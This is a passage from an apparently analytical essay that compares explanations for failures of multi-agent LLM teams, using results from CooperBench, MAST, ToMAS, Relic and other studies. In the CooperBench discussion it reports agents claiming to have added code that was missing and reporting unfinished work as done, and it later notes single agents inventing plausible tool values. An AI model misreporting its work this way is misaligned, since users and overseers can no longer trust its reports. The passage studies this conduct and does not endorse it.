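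The decline was smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests planning by agents that act in a physical setting. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while InternVL3.5-8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four. How much adding agents lowers success therefore seems to depend partly on the model.

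### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Agents in CooperBench spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which helped them avoid merge conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent's first turn included a plan, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. But when Khatua and colleagues removed the message channel, success rates did not change significantly for any of the five models.

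Part of the reason is that the benchmark repairs many conflicts itself. If an ordinary merge does not produce a working program, the benchmark keeps both agents' versions of the conflicting lines. If that also fails, a small language model tries to resolve the conflict. With GPT-5, messages raised the success rate after an ordinary merge from 13.9% to 20.4%. After the repairs, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. Communication would have helped more in a project without these repairs.

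As a further explanation, Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (agreeing where each agent will edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing what to build). Their agents were much better at spatial coordination.

Their main example involves Jinja, a program that fills templates with data. Its `groupby` function sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines of code. The agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words, and agreed that the edits would fall in lines 1161 to 1230 and on where the second option would go. The second agent then included both options in its changes to avoid a conflict, and reported that the function would treat "CA" and "ca" as different by default, when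 the correct default was to treat them as the same. Neither agent noticed the error, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues argue that a single message confirming the default would have prevented this.

Whether the agents read the task differently depends on what the second agent knew, and the account is inconsistent about that. In one passage, the first agent states the correct default and the second never confirms it, while in another the agents never discuss the value. If the first agent did state it, the second ignored or lost a fact in its own message history. If not, this was an information asymmetry, because the default was part of a feature description that only the first agent had. Either way, the agents ended up with incompatible versions of the same function, as they would have if they had read the task differently.

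The agents' instructions may have contributed. The prompt required them to prevent merge conflicts and requested exact file paths and line numbers. It did not instruct them to agree on default values or how the features should behave. Agents that write 3,000 words about line numbers are following these instructions quite closely. Khatua and colleagues report that refining the prompt helped only marginally, but the refinements they describe also mostly concern merge conflicts.

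### Plans that agents heard and did not use

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed team runs and assigned each a cause by hand. They attributed 42% of the failures to expectation, 32% to commitment and 26% to communication.

In an expectation failure, one agent clearly explains what it is doing, but the other acts as if that work did not exist. In one run, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said where its code would go. A then proceeded as if B's code would not be there, and the merge failed.

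These cases come closest to divergent readings, because the agents understand the same program in incompatible ways. In an example from the paper's appendix, one agent changed a function to accept a list of files instead of a single file, and told its partner. The partner replied that it would continue with the version it could see. After the merge, the program passed a list to code that expected one file name, and it crashed. Each agent had acted on a different understanding of the shared function, but one could equally say that the partner ignored a message, because it had received the correct information.

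Commitment failures are mostly broken promises. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Both agents had the same understanding of what the code should do, so the failure can be explained without differing interpretations of the task. An agent working alone can also report unfinished work as done.

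In the example of a communication failure, an agent asks "Which approach would you prefer?" and never gets an answer. An ignored question can lead agents to interpret the task differently, because each then continues on its own assumptions, but it is not itself a difference in interpretation.

So different readings of the task could be involved in the expectation and communication failures, which make up 68% of the 50 runs. The true share is probably much lower, since many of these agents may have agreed about the task but failed to use or answer a message. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible for the expectation failures. Models learn to be wary of claims they cannot check, but an agent that cannot see its partner's code has to rely on the partner's description of it. The broken promises complicate this hypothesis, because wariness is reasonable if partners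 often report work they have not done.

In the less common successful runs, agents made specific commitments and confirmed them. For example, they divided a file by line numbers, or one agent offered two fully described options and the other chose one. This resembles the positive evidence of understanding that Clark and Brennan describe in human conversation.

The 50 runs cannot show how much of the overall failure comes from coordination, because none of the three causes covers ordinary coding mistakes. GPT-5 teams failed 469 tasks, but a single GPT-5 agent also failed 337. Many of the failed teams may have been attempting tasks that the model could not do anyway.

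In the revised version of the paper, for a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues address this problem by looking only at pairs of features that the agents could solve separately. The best models still failed about half of these pairs as a team, which is much stronger evidence that the failures come from working together. Chance could still explain some of the failures, because a model that solves a feature once will not always solve it again. If each agent had an 80% chance of repeating its success, 36% of the teams would fail even with perfect coordination.

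The revised paper also reports that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the overhead of splitting the work is not the root cause. The result shows that a pair can do these tasks without seeing each other's code, but not how much of the gap is due to coordination, because the people were probably better at coding too. In the January results, even the best model working alone solved fewer than half the tasks.

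### Turning recorded failures into test questions

If agents fail because they do not model their partners, it should be possible to find such cases in the traces. *ToMAS* tries to do this with the MAST traces that carry at least one label for inter-agent misalignment. It turns suitable traces into questions about what a partner knew and what the other agent should have done about it. A trace qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

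- A partner has an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge.
- Another agent acts without taking it into account.
- The trace contains enough evidence to identify a better action.
- It is possible to write a reasonably clear question and answer.

Of 242 traces, 39 (16%) qualified. Another 146 could not be converted, 21 were ambiguous, and 36 had no partner whose knowledge or beliefs an agent could have modelled. The researchers had already excluded 258 AG2 traces for this last reason, since the partner in those runs was often little more than a program that executed code. If those traces are included, the share that qualified falls below 8%. Two annotators who separately labelled 18 traces agreed on 17 of them.

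The low yield suggests that MAST's misalignment category is a poor measure of theory-of-mind failures, and *ToMAS* treats the category as broader than theory of mind. It does not prove that such failures are rare, because a trace also drops out if it contains too little evidence for a clear question. The yield also varied between models. Within MetaGPT, 28 of the 53 GPT-4o traces qualified, but only 4 of the 47 Claude traces and none of the 86 CodeLlama traces did. CodeLlama had received far more misalignment labels than Qwen in MAST's comparison, so most of CodeLlama's labels were probably for something other than a failure to model a partner.

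Even some of the traces that qualified do not isolate theory of mind. For the AppWorld run that went wrong over a Spotify access token, a model could answer the question correctly just by knowing what an access token is. In another trace, an agent schedules a daily job by writing hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23, and a tester checks the schedule without checking the format. The expected answer mentions the first agent's mistaken belief, but answering mostly requires knowing the format.

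The researchers then used the 39 questions to train a small version of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on 28 new questions. The trained and untrained versions all passed the same two questions. The training had barely changed the model's internal values, so the result doesn't show whether such training could work. The scoring was also crude, because it measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer.

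### A skill that solo scores do not reveal

The main objection to this view is that modelling a partner is itself a skill of the individual model. If an agent fails to tell its partner about a username format, or hears a plan and ignores it, one can attribute the failure to the model's lack of ability just as well as to the interaction between the agents. *ToMAS* itself suggests that some of the remaining failures may reflect a gap in capability rather than in design.

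Defenders of the view can reply that a single agent building both features has no partner to keep track of, so its score does not measure that skill. Results from CooperBench support this reply. MiniMax-M2 solved 236 tasks alone and Qwen3-Coder only 141, but as teams they solved 91 and 87. *ToMAS* also cites earlier tests in which models scored above 80% on understanding a shared environment but below 40% on questions about what a partner knew, and others in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but still failed to act on them.

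However, agents can appear to lack this skill when they only lack information. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether coding agents adapted when their work depended on a change made elsewhere. Without a message about the change, two leading models and a small one all scored zero, because their context lacked a necessary fact that no skill at modelling partners would have let them guess. When the agents received a plan that included the fact, the leading models adapted every time without further help, and the small model adapted 60% of the time. The small model's remaining failures came from mistakes such as a stray edit or an incomplete update.

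Given this objection, proponents of the view can still claim that solo tests miss an important cause of team failure. But partner modelling might improve along with models' other abilities, so they can't conclude that better models would leave this cause unaffected.

### Later results on CooperBench

In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared published CooperBench runs by GPT-5.5 with their own system, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6. They also audited the benchmark and found 183 tasks whose descriptions contradicted the tests or left unclear what the tests required. For example, one description named an option `compress`, while the test called it `compression`.

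| Arrangement | GPT-5.5, all 652 tasks | GPT-5.5, 469 tasks left after the audit | Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% | 26 solved |
| Two equal agents | 50.5% | 59.1% | 13 solved |
| A lead agent and a member | 61.8% | 74.4% | not reported |
| Two equal agents using Relic | not reported | not reported | 28 solved |

The loss from splitting the work between two equal agents was 5 points with GPT-5.5, compared with 20 with GPT-5. The GPT-5.5 agents also shared a version control system, which records and combines changes to code, so the improvement could come from the newer model coordinating better or from the shared system. Claude Opus 4.6 did not show the same progress. It solved half as many of its 47 tasks in a pair as it did alone.

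Faulty task descriptions do not explain the loss. Removing the 183 tasks raised every GPT-5.5 score, but the gap between one agent and two equal agents grew slightly, to 7 points.

The strongest support for the organisational argument comes from comparing teams that used the same model. GPT-5.5 did better with a lead agent than alone. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28 tasks with Relic, up from 13. In Relic, agents propose rules for working together and the software enforces the ones they adopt. Cemri and colleagues' conjecture about better models remains open, but they seem right that a badly organised team can waste much of a model's ability.

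It is less clear that these teams succeeded because their agents understood each other better. The Relic agents reviewed each other's changes and tested the combined program before submitting it, which the agents in the January experiments could not do. These checks can catch an incompatible default even if the agents never discussed it.

Du and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate understanding from follow-through. They gave new agents, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, a set of rules an earlier team had developed for reviewing and combining code. The agents' code passed 25.4% of the tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as written text, and 41.2% when software enforced the same rules. The difference between written and enforced rules is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6 points). If it is real, agents that had all read the same rules still did somewhat worse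 because they did not follow them, much like the agents in CooperBench that agreed on a plan and then did not carry it out.

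## The view that the limits of individual models explain most failures

On this view, teams of agents fail mainly because the underlying model forgets, repeats itself, reasons badly and checks its work poorly, and it would do the same alone. For example, agents sometimes read a rule and then break it, as agents given Du and colleagues' written rules may have done. That looks more like a weakness of the model than a misunderstanding.

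Researchers have defended only parts of this view. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) argues that many of the gains reported for teams come from extra computation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that one agent can play every role in a team whose members all run on the same model. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) argues that some teams succeed because of the strength of their individual models rather than through cooperation. All three papers mostly explain why teams do well, so using their results to explain why teams fail requires a further inference.

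### Team faults in runs with one agent

Repeated steps, lost conversation history and actions that don't match the agent's reasoning make up 31.7% of MAST's labels, and agents working alone show these faults too. Albayaydh and colleagues describe coding agents that, late in long conversations, reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed. Web agents' success rate fell from 40% to 50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came inside a long interaction history, mostly because the agents lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. When a user's request left out a detail that a tool required, single agents also tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for clarification.

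*Think Locally, Explain Globally*, from IBM Research, applies MAST's failure modes directly to runs in which each agent was a single model that alternated between reasoning and using tools. The agents received records of incidents in cloud software and had to identify the component that caused each one. The paper calls many of the agents' faults "controller failures" because the model had to manage its own investigation as well as reason about it. The paper also proposes a replacement with a "deterministic controller", which is ordinary software and was not used in these runs.

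The two most common faults were step repetition and reasoning-action mismatch, which falls under inter-agent misalignment in MAST. The paper's overall percentages for the failure modes are the same as MAST's, so only its results for particular models are new evidence. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, had 86 instances of step repetition, while Gemini 3 Flash, which diagnosed incidents more accurately, had 36.

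Step repetition was common whether or not the agent found the cause. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of one group of runs and 59% of the other, although it is unclear from the wording which figure is for the successful runs. Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better. It appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. But this link is partly a matter of definition, because checking a wrong answer and approving it almost always counts as incorrect verification.

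These results show that a fault with a multi-agent label can occur with a single agent. They don't show that it has the same cause in a team, where two agents might repeat a step because each believes the step is its own job. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often the fault occurs with one agent and with several on the same tasks. This question hardly applies to many of MAST's traces, because only one agent interpreted the task in the AG2 runs that *ToMAS* excluded, which made up 61% of its initial inventory of misalignment traces.

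The IBM results also make it harder to say what a model's limits are. In the replacement system, software decides which component to examine next, and the model assesses one component at a time. With GPT-5.1, the score for naming the right cause in most of three runs rose from 8.6 to 86.1 out of 100. When the researchers put the same procedure in the single agent's prompt, the agent found 2.9% of the causes in most of three runs, compared with 88.6% when software ran the procedure. The model's inability to manage the investigation by itself is a capability limit, but redesigning the system got around it without a better model. GPT-5.1 read more than twice as much text in the new system, but Gemini 3 Flash improved from 74.3 to 92.1 while reading less than before.

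### One agent with the team's budget

Teams usually generate more text than a single agent, so a higher team score may simply reflect more computation. To control for this, Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all from 2025, on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue that required linking several facts (four in the MuSiQue questions).

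The single agent could spend the whole budget on one attempt. In the closest team design, a planner split the question into ordered steps, and a series of workers divided the budget equally and passed messages forward. Tran and Kiela also tested teams that worked on subtasks in parallel, took different roles, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two question sets.

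| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Sequential team | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% (parallel roles) |

Teams clearly outperformed single models at 100 thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because neither arrangement could produce useful reasoning with so few. The teams may also have had an advantage because the answers that workers wrote for each other did not count as thinking.

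From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent was ahead on average, but its lead over the best team shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 points at 10,000. Part of the earlier lead probably came from splitting the token limit, because four workers that share 1,000 tokens have only 250 each. The sequential team was still about four points behind at 10,000 tokens, which looks more like a real loss from passing work between agents. At a limit of 1,000 on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only about half as much visible reasoning alone as it did in the sequential team, so the teams' unused tokens do not explain the single agent's lead.

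Tran and Kiela also told a single agent to list ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MuSiQue from 33.8% to 36.9%, but it did not consistently help the open-weight models. The instruction was meant to make the model think for longer, so the gain may not come from better interpretation. If it does, the instruction corrected misreadings that a single agent made without any other agent to disagree with.

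Their theoretical argument for the single agent uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from C cannot contain more information about the answer than C does. An ideal single agent could always match the team, because it could write the same messages for itself and carry on from there.

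Real models don't use context perfectly, and a good summary can be easier for them to use than a long, confusing document. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the context given to Qwen3. The sequential team did better than the single agent when the researchers masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones. The single agent did better when they corrupted only 30% or added irrelevant sentences.

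The inequality also assumes that the single agent has access to all the information. If a specialist holds files that the lead agent cannot open, the specialist's messages give the lead new information. The loss that the inequality describes can occur in the messages between agents, and a team that drops a fact in a handoff can fail even if every member reasons well. The inequality therefore supports the rival view at least as well as this one.

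### One agent playing every part

Xu and colleagues asked whether a team needs separate agents if they all run on the same model. They tested workflows designed by two automatic methods, AFlow and their own OneFlow, running each workflow in two versions. The team version used separate calls to the model. In the single-agent version, one agent received each role's instructions in turn within a single conversation. The table shows the scores with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

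| Benchmark | AFlow, team | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

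With OneFlow, the single agent matched or slightly beat the team on every benchmark. With AFlow, the team did better on four of the six, by as much as 3.7 points on HotpotQA. The single agent was usually cheaper, since a model can reuse its processing of text already in the conversation. Running the AFlow workflow on HotpotQA cost an estimated $1.44 with the team and $0.53 with the single agent.

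Xu and colleagues also prove that the two versions produce the same conversations with the same probabilities if the tools behave predictably, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and the model generates text deterministically or with shared randomness. But the proof also assumes that the single agent has the same context as the team at each step, so it does not cover teams whose members see different parts of the task, such as the retailer's two agents.

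The single agent could see more of the history than the team members could. With the open-weight Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval, it scored 90.5% on the AFlow workflow, compared with 86.8% for the team, but it also processed 42% more input. The experiment shows that separate agents often add little when one agent can see the whole history. It does not show whether the teams scored lower because each member saw less of it.

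Even with only one agent, a model's score on a task is not a fixed limit, because it can change with how the work is organised. On DROP, GPT-4o mini scored 66.2 when it answered directly, 78.9 when told to reason step by step, and 81.7 when it followed the OneFlow workflow.

### Where teams do better

In a much broader comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team while standardising the tools, prompts and computation. Neither the single agent nor the teams did better in every case. Performance depended on whether the form of coordination suited the task, and fell when it didn't. According to Tran and Kiela's summary, teams mainly helped weaker models and in harder settings, and the benefit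 shrank or even reversed as models improved.

Teams also have an advantage when a task consists of many searches that can run at once, as *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) notes. Anthropic's research system is built for such work. Debate sometimes did better than a single agent even in Tran and Kiela's experiment. At 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly with debate and 41.9% as a single agent.

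*AgentBalance* (2025) reports that single-model systems often did worse than its teams at the same token cost. But *AgentBalance* selects models for the agents before deciding how to connect them, so its advantage may come from better models rather than teamwork. A fair comparison also has to give single agents and teams the same tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a benchmark study of industrial maintenance, single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams. This was because most of the single-agent tasks involved decisions about work orders, which used the most tokens whether a single agent or a team made them.

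### What a solo win can prove

*ToMAS* instead argues that equal-budget results point to coordination as the problem, rather than the model's capability. It cites several studies in which simpler systems matched or beat teams on the same budget.

*ToMAS* has the better argument on this point. If one agent solves a task and a team running on the same model fails it, the model was evidently capable of solving it. If model limits explained most failures, the single agent would fail at the same tasks as the team, and for the same reasons. A large lead for the single agent is therefore evidence against that view.

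Tran and Kiela's error analysis allows a partial check. They sorted 1,175 MuSiQue questions by whether the single agent and the sequential team answered correctly at 1,000 tokens.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 265 | 209 |
| Only the single agent right | 124 | 96 |
| Only the team right | 72 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 714 | 810 |

The Gemini team failed 838 questions, and a single Gemini agent also failed 714 of them (85%). For Qwen3, the overlap was 810 of 906 (89%). Some overlap would occur by chance because the questions were so hard, but if the failures had been independent, it would have been only 67% for Gemini and 74% for Qwen3. This is the best evidence for the view among these comparisons.

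The remaining 15% and 11% are the failures that model weakness explains least well. In 23 of the 124 Gemini cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Other cases might have had a different result on a second run.

The overlap does not prove that both systems failed for the same reason, since they tended to pursue different wrong answers when both were wrong. The agents also had few chances to diverge, because they were answering short factual questions without tools or private files. We should expect coordination problems to cause a larger share of failures when agents have to build compatible parts of a program, as in CooperBench.

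A fairer test would keep the model, tasks, tools, total budget and available information the same for the single agent and the team, and repeat the solo runs to see how many failures come from chance. It would also include a team in which each agent has the single agent's full budget, to separate the effect of smaller budgets from that of misunderstanding. Researchers would need to compare failures task by task as well as average scores, since two systems can have the same average and fail at different tasks.

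### Illusory coordination

If the individual models do most of a task on their own, the team might succeed even though its members barely cooperate. Illusory coordination is So and colleagues' term for this combination of high accuracy and poor collaboration.

So and colleagues studied adaptive systems, which use training examples to choose the agents' roles and the connections between them. Their main analysis used AgentDropout, a method that starts with a densely connected team and removes agents or links that seem unhelpful. The agents ran on GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model. They trained each team on one of six subjects and tested it on all six.

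They measured collaboration in two ways. The first, role alignment, is calculated for each agent as

R = S₁ × (1 − S₂)

where S₁ is the similarity between the agent's role description and its output, and S₂ is the average similarity between its output and those of the other agents. The score is high when an agent's output fits its role and differs from everyone else's. The second, connection significance, estimates how much each incoming message influenced an agent from how closely the agent's output resembles it. A language model then judges whether the message was useful, and the message's weight counts as positive or negative accordingly.

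The team trained on legal questions scored 41.8% on university science problems, higher than the 38.9% scored by the team trained on science. But its role alignment was only 22% of its level on legal questions, and its connection significance was negative. In another example from the study, a validator agent ignored the messages it received and solved the problem again. Across the six subjects, accuracy had almost no correlation with role alignment or connection significance, with coefficients between -0.123 and 0.123.

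These measures are too crude to show that cooperation was absent. An answer about physics will not closely resemble the description of a legal role, however well the agents work together. Role alignment also falls when several agents give the same correct answer. So and colleagues also had a language model apply MAST's labels to 100 logs. Six types of fault related to roles and connections made up 59.1% of the errors. One of these, step repetition, occurred in IBM's agents when they worked alone.

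In a more direct test, So and colleagues replaced a team's connections with those from a team trained on another subject. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, which supports the idea that the agents often gained little from each other's messages. The exception was MuSiQue, where agents had to combine facts from several long documents and accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

Replacing the roles lowered scores far more, by 13.0 points on average, although the model stayed the same. In the most extreme case, a team trained on true-or-false questions scored 0.6% on multiple-choice legal questions, while the team trained on legal questions scored 63.5%. Such collapses occurred, according to So and colleagues, because teams optimised for true-or-false answers could not produce valid answers in other formats. The underlying model could answer most of the legal questions, but not in the roles used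 by the true-or-false team.

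## The view that incomplete instructions and divided context are to blame

The true-or-false team in So and colleagues' study failed on legal questions because of its roles, not its model. A third view of multi-agent failure starts from cases like this and holds that competent agents will fill gaps differently when the wording of a task leaves choices open and each agent sees only part of the context. On this view, the fault lies in what the agents received rather than in their ability or teamwork.

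### How dividing a task can make it ambiguous

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that whether a request is underspecified depends on the available context as well as the wording. If the retailer has already told the orchestrator to use New York dates, "net sales for each day" is a complete request for the orchestrator. It becomes ambiguous when the work is divided and a refund agent receives those words without the instruction about dates.

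An orchestrator can easily leave out details because it usually delegates in ordinary language. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal assistants, notes that the task specification then depends entirely on the orchestrator's wording. A typed contract has fixed fields that software can check, so a missing time zone, for example, would raise an error.

Small chances of disagreement also add up across choices. Suppose a request leaves ten choices open, each between two options, and each agent takes the more obvious option nine times in ten. If two agents choose independently, they agree on any one choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but on all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). Agents built on the same model would agree more often because they share habits, but giving the whole job to one agent avoids disagreement between agents altogether.

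### Two accounts from June 2025

Two companies that build agents described the problem within a day of each other. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was first. Its *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an orchestrator that has to produce a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. A final agent then has to combine a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. with a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original.

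Yan argues that sending both subagents the original request is not enough. In a real product, the user and the orchestrator have probably exchanged several messages, and the orchestrator has looked things up before dividing the work. Any detail from these earlier steps could affect what the request means. His first principle is therefore to share full traces, not just individual messages.

Even then, two subagents that work at the same time cannot see each other's work, so the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws a bird has chosen a style even if it never mentions style, so the other agent has no message to object to. Yan advised using one agent that works through the task in order, and adding a model that compresses the history if it grows too long.

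The Flappy Bird example is hypothetical, but Yan also gives a real one. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because of slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025, it was more common for one model to both decide on the edit and make it. However, a stronger second model might have interpreted the same descriptions correctly, so the example also fits the view about model limits.

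Anthropic published its account the next day. Its engineers had seen the same kind of failure when subagents received the vague brief about the semiconductor shortage, but they kept the subagents and improved the briefs. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Extra computation may explain much of that improvement, since token usage accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on a separate browsing benchmark.

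The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic also warned that multi-agent systems suit most coding tasks poorly, because the agents depend on each other's work. Two subagents running the same search wastes money, but two subagents making incompatible choices in one program breaks the program. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes much the same behaviour that Anthropic reported, in another research system. Subagents given a bare instruction searched aimlessly or rechecked facts that the main agent had already confirmed.

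Neither company published how often vague briefs caused a failure. Their accounts make the mechanism credible, but they say little about its share.

### What the companies have written since

Ten months later, Cognition was running multi-agent systems itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that a narrower kind now works, in which several agents contribute ideas or checks but only one makes changes. He still sees little real use of agents that write in parallel.

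Cognition has also built a version of Devin that splits a large job among other Devins. Early on, managing agents gave overly detailed instructions, which backfired when the manager did not know the code well. This suggests that more detail in a brief helps only if whoever writes it knows the right details. Managers also assumed that the agents under them had information that only the manager had, and agents did not pass on discoveries that other agents needed. Yan attributes several of these faults to how the models were trained, so his explanation has moved some way towards the other two views.

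Yan found that Cognition's reviewing agent works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's context, which is evidence against sharing everything. The reviewer catches an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan suggests that a short context helps the model concentrate, and that a reviewer who has not seen the instructions can question a mistaken request. If so, a separate context protects against shared misreadings.

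Anthropic has become more cautious about when to use teams of agents. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the company's January 2026 guide warned that most developers do not need teams and that teams use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

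The company has also published an apparent counterexample to Yan's advice. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in a shared codebase, at a cost of $20,000, and used it to build the Linux operating system. Yan replies that such projects have a simple success criterion that anyone can verify, which most software lacks. If he is right, parallel writing worked here because the task was unusually well specified. But the agents also needed separate pieces of work. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, when every agent had the task of making Linux boot, they all hit the same bug and their fixes conflicted. Progress resumed when the testing software gave each agent different files.

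### One Python class under four specifications

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested the argument in an experiment on 51 Python classes. A class bundles stored data with the methods (small functions) that use it, so anyone who writes a method has to know how the class stores its data. A line such as "add to the job_listings list" includes that information, while "Publish positions" leaves it out.

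In the solo condition, one agent wrote the whole class and saw its constructor, the code that sets up the data. In the team condition, two agents wrote alternate methods without seeing the constructor or communicating. Their style instructions conflicted, with one told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which look up each record by a key. A program then pasted their methods together. The table gives the average share of tests passed.

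| Specification | Sonnet 4, one agent | Sonnet 4, two agents | Haiku 4.5, one agent | Haiku 4.5, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 86.6% | 61.1% |
| L1: full descriptions, no examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 75.5% | 36.7% |
| L2: simplified descriptions that do not name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| L3: method names and parameters only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 55.2% | 25.4% |

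With Sonnet 4, the full specification more than doubled the team's score. The worked examples helped most, raising the score by 15 points with Sonnet and 24 with Haiku. Naming the data structures in the descriptions (the step from L2 to L1) added only five to seven points. An example that prints the stored data shows exactly what the data should look like, and the agents seem to have found that harder to override than a description.

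But the single agent gained almost as much from a better specification as the team did, about 33 points with Sonnet. The gap between them stayed near 30 points at every level of detail, with no significant trend. This is a problem for the view, because if vague wording hurts teams mainly by letting agents diverge, we would expect the gap to widen as detail is removed. It does widen in relative terms, with the Sonnet team getting 66% of the single agent's score at L0 and 44% at L3. Even with the fullest specification, though, the team was 25 to 30 points behind.

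### Missing facts and incompatible choices

Part of that gap exists because only the single agent saw the constructor. Chacón Sartori therefore ran a second experiment on 50 of the tasks with Sonnet 4, showing or hiding the constructor in both conditions. These are the averages over the four specifications.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% | 11.2 points |
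| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% | 15.3 points |
| Cost of splitting the work | 15.7 points | 19.8 points | |

The best cell (72.3%) and the worst (41.2%) differ by about 31 points, and this drop can be broken down in two ways. Splitting the work first lowers the score by 15.7 points, and then hiding the constructor lowers it by another 15.3. Hiding the constructor first lowers it by 11.2 points, and then splitting the work lowers it by another 19.8. Chacón Sartori calls the loss from hiding the constructor "information asymmetry" and the loss from splitting the work "coordination", and concludes that coordination is the larger.

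The information part is solid evidence for the third view because it compares like with like, and the fix is to share a few lines of code. Showing the constructor also cut the conflicts that software could detect between the two agents' code from 1.3 per task to 0.6.

The coordination part is harder to interpret because one team agent was always told to use lists and the other dictionaries, while the single agent was never given such an instruction. An agent told both to keep a constructor that sets up a dictionary and to store everything in lists has contradictory instructions, and might write bad code even when working alone. Chacón Sartori argues that the loss of 15.7 points with the constructor visible shows that the gap is not an artefact of these instructions, but the team agents still had them in that condition. The experiment included neither a team without the opposing preferences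 nor a single agent with one of them, and these comparisons would have settled the matter. The team agents also ran at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

Chacón Sartori points out that agents in practice do inherit conflicting habits from old prompts, so the set-up is plausible. But the loss of 15.7 to 19.8 points comes from splitting work between agents that were told to disagree. Both models are also 2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude. The exact figures may not carry over to other models or to agents that can talk to each other.

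### A third agent to merge the code

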